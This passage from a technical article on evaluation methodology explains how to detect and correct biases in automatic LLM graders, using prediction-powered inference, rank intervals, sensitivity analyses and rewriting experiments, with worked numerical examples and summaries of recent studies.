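The recorded pass rates are 66% and 69% in both cases, so the analyst needs human labels on each model's answers to tell the cases apart. With a random labelled sample from each model, the analyst could use the difference estimator, which doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity. The analyst would subtract an average error of 6 points for A and 11 for B, giving the same 60% and 58%.

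Several studies have found differences much larger than 7.5 points. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as graders with 15 models as answerers. Sensitivity was high in nearly every pairing, but specificity depended heavily on which model had written the answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models often carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent solution, which makes it harder to notice.

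A gap that wide can make equally good models get very different scores. If both models solved 40% of the problems and the grader passed 95% of correct solutions, the recorded pass rates would be 57% and 88%.

A grader's sensitivity can also differ between models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked the individual steps of solutions to hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.09% of those in GPT-5's. If whole answers followed the same pattern and both models were right 60% of the time, this would lower GPT-5's score by almost 5 points relative to Gemini's. The study also supports the finding about persuasive errors, since all three graders it examined caught a larger share of Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes than of the two stronger models' mistakes.

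The bias takes another form when a grader marks answers by comparing them with its own. A mistake the grader shares counts as correct, and a right answer to a question the grader got wrong counts as an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. These marking errors led graders to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones.

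The size of the effect depends on how often two models make the same mistake. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. If the grader were also wrong on half the questions a model misses, it would pass 0.5 × 60% = 30% of an average model's wrong answers and 0.5 × 97% = 49% of a close relative's. Its specificity would then be 0.70 for the average model and 0.51 for the close relative.

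Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each combination of model and grader. This is a sensible default, although the rates don't always differ between models. In Fiedler's tests, the same grader had very different values of J for two models' biology answers but similar values for their mathematics answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists combining several prompts or repeated grades among the usual remedies, but this is unlikely to remove the problem, because a persuasive mistake will probably persuade the grader each time.

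### False positives at high agreement

Many researchers check a grader against human graders on a small sample, report high agreement, and then run ordinary significance tests on the raw grades. Arawjo simulated this practice for comparisons between models or prompts that had no true difference. A sound test at the usual threshold should find a significant difference in 5% of such comparisons.

With scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common where agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". They returned to the normal rate only when agreement exceeded 0.99. The pattern was the same for several other agreement statistics, including weighted kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With continuous scores, the risk of a false positive kept rising as human and automatic scores became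 more correlated. With pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Grader bias creates a false difference between conditions when it affects them unequally. A shift that is the same for every output cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other, but an extra half-point for only one condition remains in the result. A precise grader makes this false difference easier to detect.

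Suppose two conditions have 200 outputs each and the same true quality, with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores one condition 0.3 too high relative to the other and also adds random noise:

| Standard deviation of the grader's noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true scores | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a false positive | 85% | 77% | 56% | 27% |

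The bias is the same in every column, but it shows more clearly when the grader is less noisy. The most precise grader, which looks best in a validation study, is therefore the most likely to produce a false finding. Grading more outputs also raises this risk, because averaging removes the noise but not the bias. When grades are whole numbers, the risk eventually falls as noise decreases, because rounding removes a nearly noiseless grader's small bias.

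Arawjo also evaluated nine standard significance tests corrected with prediction-powered inference. Averaged over the simulated scenarios with random labelling, each corrected test gave false positives 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 17% for the uncorrected tests. On real grades, the uncorrected tests gave false positives in 57% to 97% of trials and the corrected ones in 4% to 6%. Arawjo made the real-data trials deliberately harsh by using a different automatic grader for each condition. An evaluation that uses one grader throughout should have fewer false positives than these trials did.

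The corrected tests were also better at finding real differences than tests on the human labels alone. The corrected two-group t-test detected a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations 44% of the time, compared with 17% using only the human labels. These results assume that people label a random sample. When the simulated labels weren't from a random sample, the paired t-test's error rate stayed close to 5% on average, but the error rate of Friedman's rank-based test reached 59% in the worst scenario.

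### A hidden gain and a spurious finding

Arawjo gives two examples of raw grades distorting a comparison. In one, the interview-practice tool, the grader's bias toward longer responses hid the benefit of a plain-writing prompt. The 95% interval for the change in raw score ran from −1.15 to 0.98 points, so a developer would probably have dropped the new prompt.

A routine check of the grader would not have revealed the problem, because its agreement with the human labels was 0.83, which is in the "almost perfect" range. The problem appeared only when the developer used the human labels to correct the comparison.

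Arawjo set the simulated length bias to nearly cancel the true gain of 1.5 points. Over 60 repetitions, the average gain was 0.24 points before correction and 1.46 after. But with only 15 labels per version, the correction changed the verdict from "no difference" to "better" in only about 63% of repetitions.

The other demonstration uses real grades and has the opposite result. Six small or mid-sized models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, graded 860 essays by American students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and the question was whether writing quality differed between them. In the story accompanying the data, the researcher follows what many would consider good practice, using the average of all six models' grades as the final score and having two people independently score 30 random essays per topic without knowing the topic. Weighted kappa between the automatic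 and human scores is 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement".

A test on the raw automatic grades found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs differed significantly, and essays on distance learning scored 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes. But trained people had also graded all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The automatic graders had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and those about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Errors this small hardly affect kappa on a five-point scale.

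After correction with the 120 labelled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). To check that this wasn't luck, Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times. The corrected analysis showed both an overall difference and at least one differing pair in 3.7% of the draws. The median kappa was 0.63, so the researcher would usually have found it reassuring.

Testing the human labels alone also gave a false finding in 3.7% of the draws. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence against testing raw grades, but it doesn't show that the automatic grades were worth having. The automatic grades helped by making 30 human labels per topic about as informative as 47. The same calculation applies to four models instead of four topics.

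### From corrected differences to ranges of ranks

A leaderboard usually gives each model a single rank, which doesn't show how uncertain the order is. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) instead gives each model a range of possible ranks, calculated from a few human comparisons and many automatic ones. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a version for leaderboards where the models to compare are chosen as votes come in. For stored grades of answers to a fixed set of questions, an analyst can combine their method with Arawjo's advice as follows.

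1. Choose questions at random and have people grade every model's answer to each of them.
2. For each pair of models, take the difference between their grades on every question, and apply PPI++ to these differences instead of to the grades themselves.
3. Draw a new set of labelled questions and a new set of unlabelled ones at random with replacement. Keep all the models' grades and human labels for a question together. Recalculate the weights and the corrected differences, and rank the models again.
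4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of each difference is its standard error.
5. In each repetition, find the pair whose difference moved furthest from its original value, measured in standard errors. The distance that 95% of the repetitions stay within is the multiplier for all the margins of error.
6. Treat one model as better than another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero.

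A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

Taking differences in step 2 removes the effect of question difficulty that both models share. If two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate questions. Step 3 repeats the whole correction because the error estimates are uncertain too. Correcting the scores once and then resampling only the corrected scores gives intervals that are too narrow.

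The re-rankings in step 3 also show how often each model comes first, which is useful as a description, but the final ranges should come from steps 5 and 6, which account for the number of comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if each pair had its own 95% interval, some of the 45 would probably be wrong. The Šidák correction, a standard adjustment, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.63 for four models (six pairs) and to 3.25 for ten. Step 5 usually gives a slightly smaller multiplier because it accounts for the overlap between pairs that share a model.

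The number of comparisons depends on whether the developer needs a range for one model or ranges that must hold for all models at once, a distinction made in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). A developer that wants a range only for its own model among ten needs nine comparisons, with a multiplier of about 2.77.

Resampling is unreliable when there are few labelled questions, and Arawjo advises against it below 100. In Arawjo's example, eight prompts sorted support tickets with known correct answers. With 20 tickets, the highest-scoring prompt was an inferior one 43% of the time. Resampled intervals, even after the Šidák correction, missed at least one of the 28 true differences in about 90% of trials. Intervals from a formula for paired pass-or-fail data missed at least one in 0.6% of trials, but they were so wide that they almost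 never ruled out even the worst prompt. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out 97% of the time. For a small labelled sample, an analyst should replace steps 3 to 5 with standard errors from a formula and the Šidák multiplier.

Votes from a public leaderboard need another adjustment because the site often shows some pairs of models more than others, for instance to decide between two closely matched models. Sargent and colleagues point out that an ordinary fit gives these pairs more influence, which can produce a wrong ranking however many votes there are. Their method divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so the log has to contain this probability. The method also estimates a separate weight for the automatic grader on each pair, so that it relies less on the grader where the grader predicts people's votes poorly.

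The order of models can be very uncertain even on a large leaderboard. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics ranking from October 2026, where the first-place model could rank anywhere from 1 to 29. The ranges for the top five models covered 27 ranks on average.

### How correction turns a ranking into ties

Correction often makes a ranking less certain. Suppose models C and D join A and B, and each model has 5,000 automatic grades and 200 human labels, on different questions for each model. The grader's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 for all four, but the analyst doesn't know that and estimates them separately. With the multiplier of 2.63 for six comparisons, the possible ranks are:

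| Model | Recorded rate | Corrected rate | Ranks from raw grades | Ranks from human labels alone | Ranks from Rogan–Gladen | Ranks from PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 81% | 85% | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| C | 75% | 75% | 2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2 |
| B | 69% | 65% | 3 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| A | 66% | 60% | 4 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 3–4 |

After correction, the gap between A and B is 5 points, with a margin of 16.6 points for Rogan–Gladen, 12.7 for the human labels alone and 10.1 for PPI++, so none of the three methods separates them. PPI++ would need nearly 900 labels per model to do so. The raw grades appear to settle the whole order, because the gap between A and B is 3 points with a margin of 2.5, but that margin is valid only if the grader's errors don't differ by model.

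The Rogan–Gladen correction widens the gap between D and A from 15 points to 25, but it can't rank C. PPI++ does best here and still ranks D first. The tie between A and B doesn't matter if the only decision is which model to deploy.

An analyst could get a much clearer ranking by pooling all 800 labels to estimate one sensitivity and one specificity. The gap between A and B would then be 5 ± 4.2 points, with B ahead. That ranking would be correct in this example because the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on all four models. But the extra precision comes entirely from assuming this. If the specificity on B's answers were 0.6, the same calculation would put the wrong model clearly ahead.

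### Recovering the Chatbot Arena ranking

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues tested whether the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers a known ranking. They used six older models from Chatbot Arena, whose win rates in human votes ranged from 85.0% for GPT-4 to 20.9% for LLaMA-13B. The closest pair, Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B, were 5.8 percentage points apart. They estimated the grader's error rates separately for each model from a random share of the votes, ranked the models on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

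| Grader | Share of votes used as labels | Full order correct, raw | Full order correct, corrected | Pairs in the wrong order, raw | Pairs in the wrong order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% | 0.39 | 0.25 |

(The last two columns are averages out of 15 pairs, converted from the Kendall correlations that the team reports.)

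Gemini-3-Flash never produced the right order from raw grades, but it had only one pair wrong on average, so it must have made a single swap nearly every time. A correction with shared error rates would have kept that swap and left the success rate at 0%, while separate error rates raised the success rate to 37%. The average number of misplaced pairs fell less, from 1.00 to 0.82, because the correction sometimes introduced new mistakes when it fixed the original one.

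GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already right in 86% of the trials, and correcting it with 10% of the votes as labels made it right less often. Each model had its own estimated error rates, and the noise in those estimates could change the order. With 40% of the votes as labels, the correction helped again, partly because the raw ranking got worse when it used 60% of the votes instead of 90%.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, ranking the models by the labelled votes alone. Doing so might have recovered the order just as often, since no grader that Lee and colleagues tested on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat human votes alone.

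## Testing an adjusted result and deciding when to re-grade

An adjusted result depends on assumptions that the analyst often can't confirm from the recorded grades, such as how much of the effect of answer length on grades is bias. Four tests can expose a bad assumption. From least to most effort, they are planting a known bias in simulated grades, varying the assumed size of the bias, predicting held-back human grades, and re-grading some answers after editing them.

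Suppose an automatic grader scores two models from 0 to 100 on the same questions. Model X averages 70 points and 2,600 characters per answer, and model Y averages 66 points and 1,800 characters. A regression estimates that every extra 100 characters adds 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.9. X's answers are 800 characters longer, so the correction takes 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 points off its 4-point lead and puts Y ahead by 0.8. The evaluator needs to decide whether to believe this reversal.

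### Planting a known bias

To test the correction, the analyst invents true scores, adds a bias of known size and some noise, and runs the correction on the result. Here the analyst could keep the real answer lengths, make X truly 2 points better than Y, add 0.6 points per 100 characters, and check whether the correction returns a gap of about 2. One run may come close by luck, so the analyst repeats the test a few hundred times with fresh noise. The method fails if the average estimate is off, or if its 95% intervals contain the true gap much less than 95% of the time. It should also find no bias when the analyst adds none.

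A test is too easy if it plants only the kind of bias that the statistical model assumes. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tests a way of combining graders with five distortions. Two shift every grade up or down. In the other three, graders become too critical, become too generous, or avoid the extremes of the scale. A severity term can remove the shifts but may miss the rest, for instance when a grader's errors on good and weak answers cancel out.

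Passing this test shows that the method works when real grades behave like the simulated ones. It doesn't show that they do.

### Varying the size of the bias

A sensitivity analysis shows how large the bias must be to change the conclusion. In the example, X's lead disappears at a bias of 4 / 8 = 0.5 points per 100 characters.

| Assumed length bias per 100 characters | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
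|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's lead after correction | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

The tipping point of 0.5 points is inside the regression's interval, so the evaluator can't tell from the records which model is better. If the tipping point had been 2 points, the evaluator could reasonably have stopped without re-grading.

The regression's confidence interval is usually too narrow a range of bias values to test, because it covers only sampling error. Even if the estimated length effect of 0.6 is exactly right, the bias is only 0.3 if half of that effect comes from useful content. A safer range runs from zero to the largest bias that outside evidence makes plausible. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with other defensible reference standards and other shapes for the length effect.

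Measuring the grader directly can help to set the range. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to write close variants of answers to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, and measured how much four graders' judgements changed. The sensitivity was generally fairly large and differed considerably between graders, so a range measured on one may not suit another.

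### Predicting human grades

If the records include human grades, the analyst can test the correction without new grading by holding some of those grades back, fitting the correction to the rest and predicting the held-back grades. For each model, the human grade minus the corrected grade should average about zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this condition "transport" and treats it as the fundamental requirement for estimating a new system's quality from corrected scores.

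Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, the corrected grades average half a point too low for X and half a point too high for Y, across 50 held-back answers from each. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, each average error has a standard error of 0.14, so chance probably doesn't explain them. The correction has failed, understating X's lead by a full point. Pooling the errors from both models would have hidden this, because they cancel out.

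A correction meant for future models needs a harder version of the test, in which the analyst holds back all the human grades for one model at a time. The correction should also predict the held-back grades better than the raw automatic grades do.

This test measures how well the adjusted scores predict human judgments, which may be the wrong standard. If people also favour long answers, a sound length correction can make those predictions worse. An evaluator who wants scores free of length bias has to change the length of some answers and grade them again.

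### Editing a sample of answers

In the example, the regression predicts that removing 500 characters from an answer lowers its score by 5 × 0.6 = 3 points. To check this, the analyst picks 100 of X's answers at random, has a language model cut 500 characters from each while keeping every claim, and gives the shortened answers to the same grader with the same instructions. If scores drop by much less than 3 points, the regression counted something else, probably content, as length bias.

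Rewriting a response to change one feature also changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the feature under study. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of better spelling. *RATE* proposes a solution for reward models.

Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. The analyst then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites, since both have the corrected spelling:

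effect of the feature = score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a feature that should have no effect, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They planted a misleading pattern by adding typos only to reviews that did. These are the scores for two of the reviews, where typos affected 30% of the words in the first:

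| Original review | Score of original | After one rewrite | After changing it back | Effect of a vowel, from original and first rewrite | Effect of a vowel, from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

As the team added more typos, the single-rewrite method and the naive method, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the feature, both showed a growing penalty for vowels. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

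Reber and colleagues then studied real reward models, where the naive method gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. An analyst should therefore be wary of a length coefficient estimated only from recorded grades, although a regression with terms for models and questions controls for more than the naive method does.

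Double rewriting assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, but changing length may not, because a rewriter can lose information when it shortens an answer and invent some when it lengthens one. The analyst should read a sample of the edits. Removing a feature from answers that have it can also have a different effect from adding it to answers that don't.

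Suppose X's 100 answers average 70 originally, 69.5 after shortening and 71 after the rewriter restores their length. The original and shortened versions differ by only 0.5 points because the rewriter's tidier prose added a point to the shortened version. The shortened and restored versions differ by 1.5 points, or 0.3 per 100 characters, which is half the regression's estimate.

If the differences for individual answers have a standard deviation of 4, the 95% interval for the length effect is 0.14 to 0.46 points per 100 characters, entirely below the tipping point of 0.5. X's lead at equal length is then 4 − 8 × 0.3 = 1.6 points, and the evaluator should reject the reversal. This calculation ignores sampling error in the two models' raw averages, which the final interval should include.

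The test can be very cheap for short answers. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, and *Who Drifted* puts the price of one call to a strong grader, with about 600 tokens of input, at $0.00156. At those prices, rewriting and grading 100 answers would cost less than a dollar. If the records contain no human grades, it makes sense to run this test before paying people to grade answers.

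### What editing experiments have found

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced CALM, an early large set of such experiments. It covers 12 biases and six graders, with 150 to 500 examples per bias. For some biases, the team used GPT-4o to edit an answer, for instance by making it longer or adding a fake citation. For others, they reordered the answers or changed the instructions, for instance by telling the grader that 90% of people preferred one answer.

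They recorded how often the verdict stayed the same after the change, and also how often it stayed the same when they repeated the comparison without any change:

| Grader | No change | Fake citation | Claimed majority | Answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 61.0% | 83.2% |

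The other columns need to be compared with the first. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added and 14.4% when nothing was added, so the citation had little or no detectable effect. ChatGPT changed 33.8% with the citation and 9.4% without it. An analyst who edits answers should likewise have the grader mark some unedited ones twice.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a harsher test of 18 graders on 12 biases. It starts from pairs of answers where people preferred one. For biases such as length and confident tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the feature to the answer people rejected and weakens or removes it in the one they preferred. The score is the share of a grader's correct verdicts that become wrong.

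Averaged over the biases, this share ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model trained specifically for grading. For length alone, it ranged from 11.2% to 73.8%. Some graders that did well on the unedited pairs were still easy to mislead, so good accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't rule out a large bias.

A correction can't use these percentages as the size of the bias, because the edits deliberately put the better answer at a disadvantage, which may seldom happen with real answers. Automatic editing may also change which answer is better. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the better answer was still better after editing, and only 291 of 500 pairs edited for length passed. Some of the others may have failed because Gemini disagreed with the human preference even before the edits, or because the added length misled it too.

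### Biases that all graders share

Comparing graders with one another can't reveal a bias they all have. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four graders preferred the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time, and two people preferred it 57% of the time on average.

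If the panel had been the other four graders, their agreement would have looked reassuring, and correcting for severity would have left the bias in place. Sixty human verdicts are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is large for most of the graders.

Graders from different companies can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each item was the majority choice among 100 human labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. "Contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of the items, but it made up 51% of the wrong answers on those 51 items.

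Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = graders / (1 + (graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent graders with the same error rates. Giving some graders more weight closed at most 11% of this gap, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

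A grader's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders with about 541,000 judgements. Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement score of 0.992 out of 1, yet it favoured one of the two answer positions 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position about 63% of the time. The study shows that a bias can be highly repeatable, but it doesn't measure biases that graders share.

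Norman and colleagues also found almost no length bias, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every grader. But in Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded answer 44 percentage points more often than the short one, although its correlation in Norman's larger study was 0.001. The tasks and prompts differed, but a correlation can also be near zero because the longer answers happened to be worse. Recorded grades can therefore understate a bias as well as overstate it, so editing the answers is the better test.

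### Missing lengths and interacting biases

Suppose a grader adds a point for every 500 characters from 2,000 to 3,000 and nothing after that, and all of a model's answers exceed 3,000. Every answer gets the same two-point bonus, so a regression on these answers finds no length bias. Adjusting the scores to a length of 2,000 characters then subtracts nothing, when it should subtract two points. Cutting some answers to 2,000 characters and re-grading them would reveal the bonus.

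Plotting each model's answer lengths is a quick first check for such gaps. Grading an edited answer shows how the grader treats a shorter text, but finding out what the model would write if asked to be brief requires a new output.

Biases can also depend on one another. If headings add 0.5 points to short answers and 1.5 points to long ones, a regression with a single heading term may estimate the effect at about 1 point. The correction will then subtract too much from short answers and too little from long ones. To detect this, the analyst can edit some answers into short and long versions, each with and without headings. If the effect of headings differs with length, the regression needs a term for the combination of headings and length.

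Reducing one bias may increase another. Soumik tried a prompt that combined reasoning steps, scoring criteria and a second grading with the answers swapped. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people more often on ordinary questions, but its excess preference for markdown rose from 68 to 73 percentage points.

Researchers have shown that worthless outputs can still score well on a length-adjusted leaderboard, because adjusting for length leaves the grader's other biases in place. An evaluator should therefore call such scores length-adjusted, not unbiased.

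### When the grader or the questions change

Switching to a new grader version can change scores in a way that looks like a change in the models. In Sunkavalli's essay study, switching versions could lower a group's scores by 133 points with no change in the writing. Correcting both versions with human-scored essays reduced this false drop to 0.1 points.

Re-grading a fixed set of outputs, as Sunkavalli did, can detect a change of grader, because the outputs stay the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this after every change of provider, model version, numerical precision or settings. In *Who Drifted*, the method identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs.

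Frequent checks need a statistical test designed for continuous monitoring to avoid excess false alarms. In the same study, an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new grade, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can lose its agreement with people because users start to ask for different things. A fixed set of old outputs can't reveal this, so the evaluator also needs human grades for some recent ones.

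### Choosing an adjustment after seeing the ranking

An analyst who tries many corrections and reports the most interesting one will often report a fluke. If 20 corrections each had an independent 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Corrections of the same grades tend to give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

The usual protection is to fix the features, the shape of each effect and the reference standard before calculating any adjusted ranking. Sunkavalli did this before collecting the data, and also set a threshold for rank changes that accounted for searching all 66 pairs of graders. The largest reversal after a severity correction was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 threshold. Someone who picked out the most striking pair before setting a threshold might have reported that reversal as a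 discovery.

If the analyst has already seen the results, the best remaining option is to run every defensible version and report how many of them put each model first.

### When to re-analyse, re-grade or generate new outputs

The choice depends on what the records lack:

| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The conclusion holds for every plausible size of the bias, and the available tests support the correction | Re-analysis |
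| The conclusion changes within the plausible range, but an edited sample narrows the range enough to settle it | Re-analysis, using the measured effect |
| The grader missed errors, gave nearly everything the same score, or ranks outputs differently after a version change | Re-grading |
| The conclusion may depend on which grader the evaluator chose | Re-grading a random sample with other graders and with people |
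| The question is about answers the model never gave, such as short ones, or revisions that a wrong grade prevented | New outputs |

If the result is still uncertain and no decision depends on it, reporting a tie is cheaper than any of these.

Evaluations with only one grader deserve particular suspicion. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five graders ranked the same models on MT-Bench, and the choice of grader determined which of three models came first. On a second benchmark, four of the five graders produced the same order. An analyst with only one grader's records can't tell how much the ranking depends on the grader.

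A newer grader isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax M2 as graders. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the datasets. Evaluators should therefore test a replacement on human-graded outputs from their own task. Asking the same grader repeatedly is unlikely to help much. On one dataset, a majority vote over five attempts raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

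The new grader also shouldn't see the old grades. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low earlier score the team had picked at random. This lowered the average grade from seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up with one model and one task, neither a warning to ignore the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

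### What to report

A reader should be able to see what the correction changed and which assumptions it needed. For models X and Y, the report could contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model would score higher if both wrote equally long answers with the same content? |
| Raw result | X 70, Y 66 |
| Adjusted result | X ahead by 1.6 points |
| Reference standard | The same automatic grader without its reward for extra wording; no human grades |
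| Assumptions | Extra wording earns the same credit from both models, at the same rate over the full 800 characters; the rewriter kept every claim |
| Sensitivity range | X leads by 4.0 points with no length bias and by 1.6 with the measured bias, and trails by 0.8 with the regression's estimate; the order changes at 0.5 points per 100 characters |
| Tests | 100 of X's answers rewritten twice; regression predicted a 3-point drop, observed drop 1.5 |
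| Other versions tried | Every other correction the analyst calculated, with its result |
| Records | Exact grader version and instructions; numbers of valid grades, ties and unreadable replies |

The report should show the raw and adjusted results side by side, because a reader who disagrees with the adjustment needs the original figures. It should also include the regression's estimate, even though the editing test contradicted it, because leaving it out would make the result look more certain than it is.

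The way software records unreadable replies can distort measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, and accuracy appeared to rise by as much as 32 percentage points. But when their software couldn't read a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't count how often this happened. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from these default votes.
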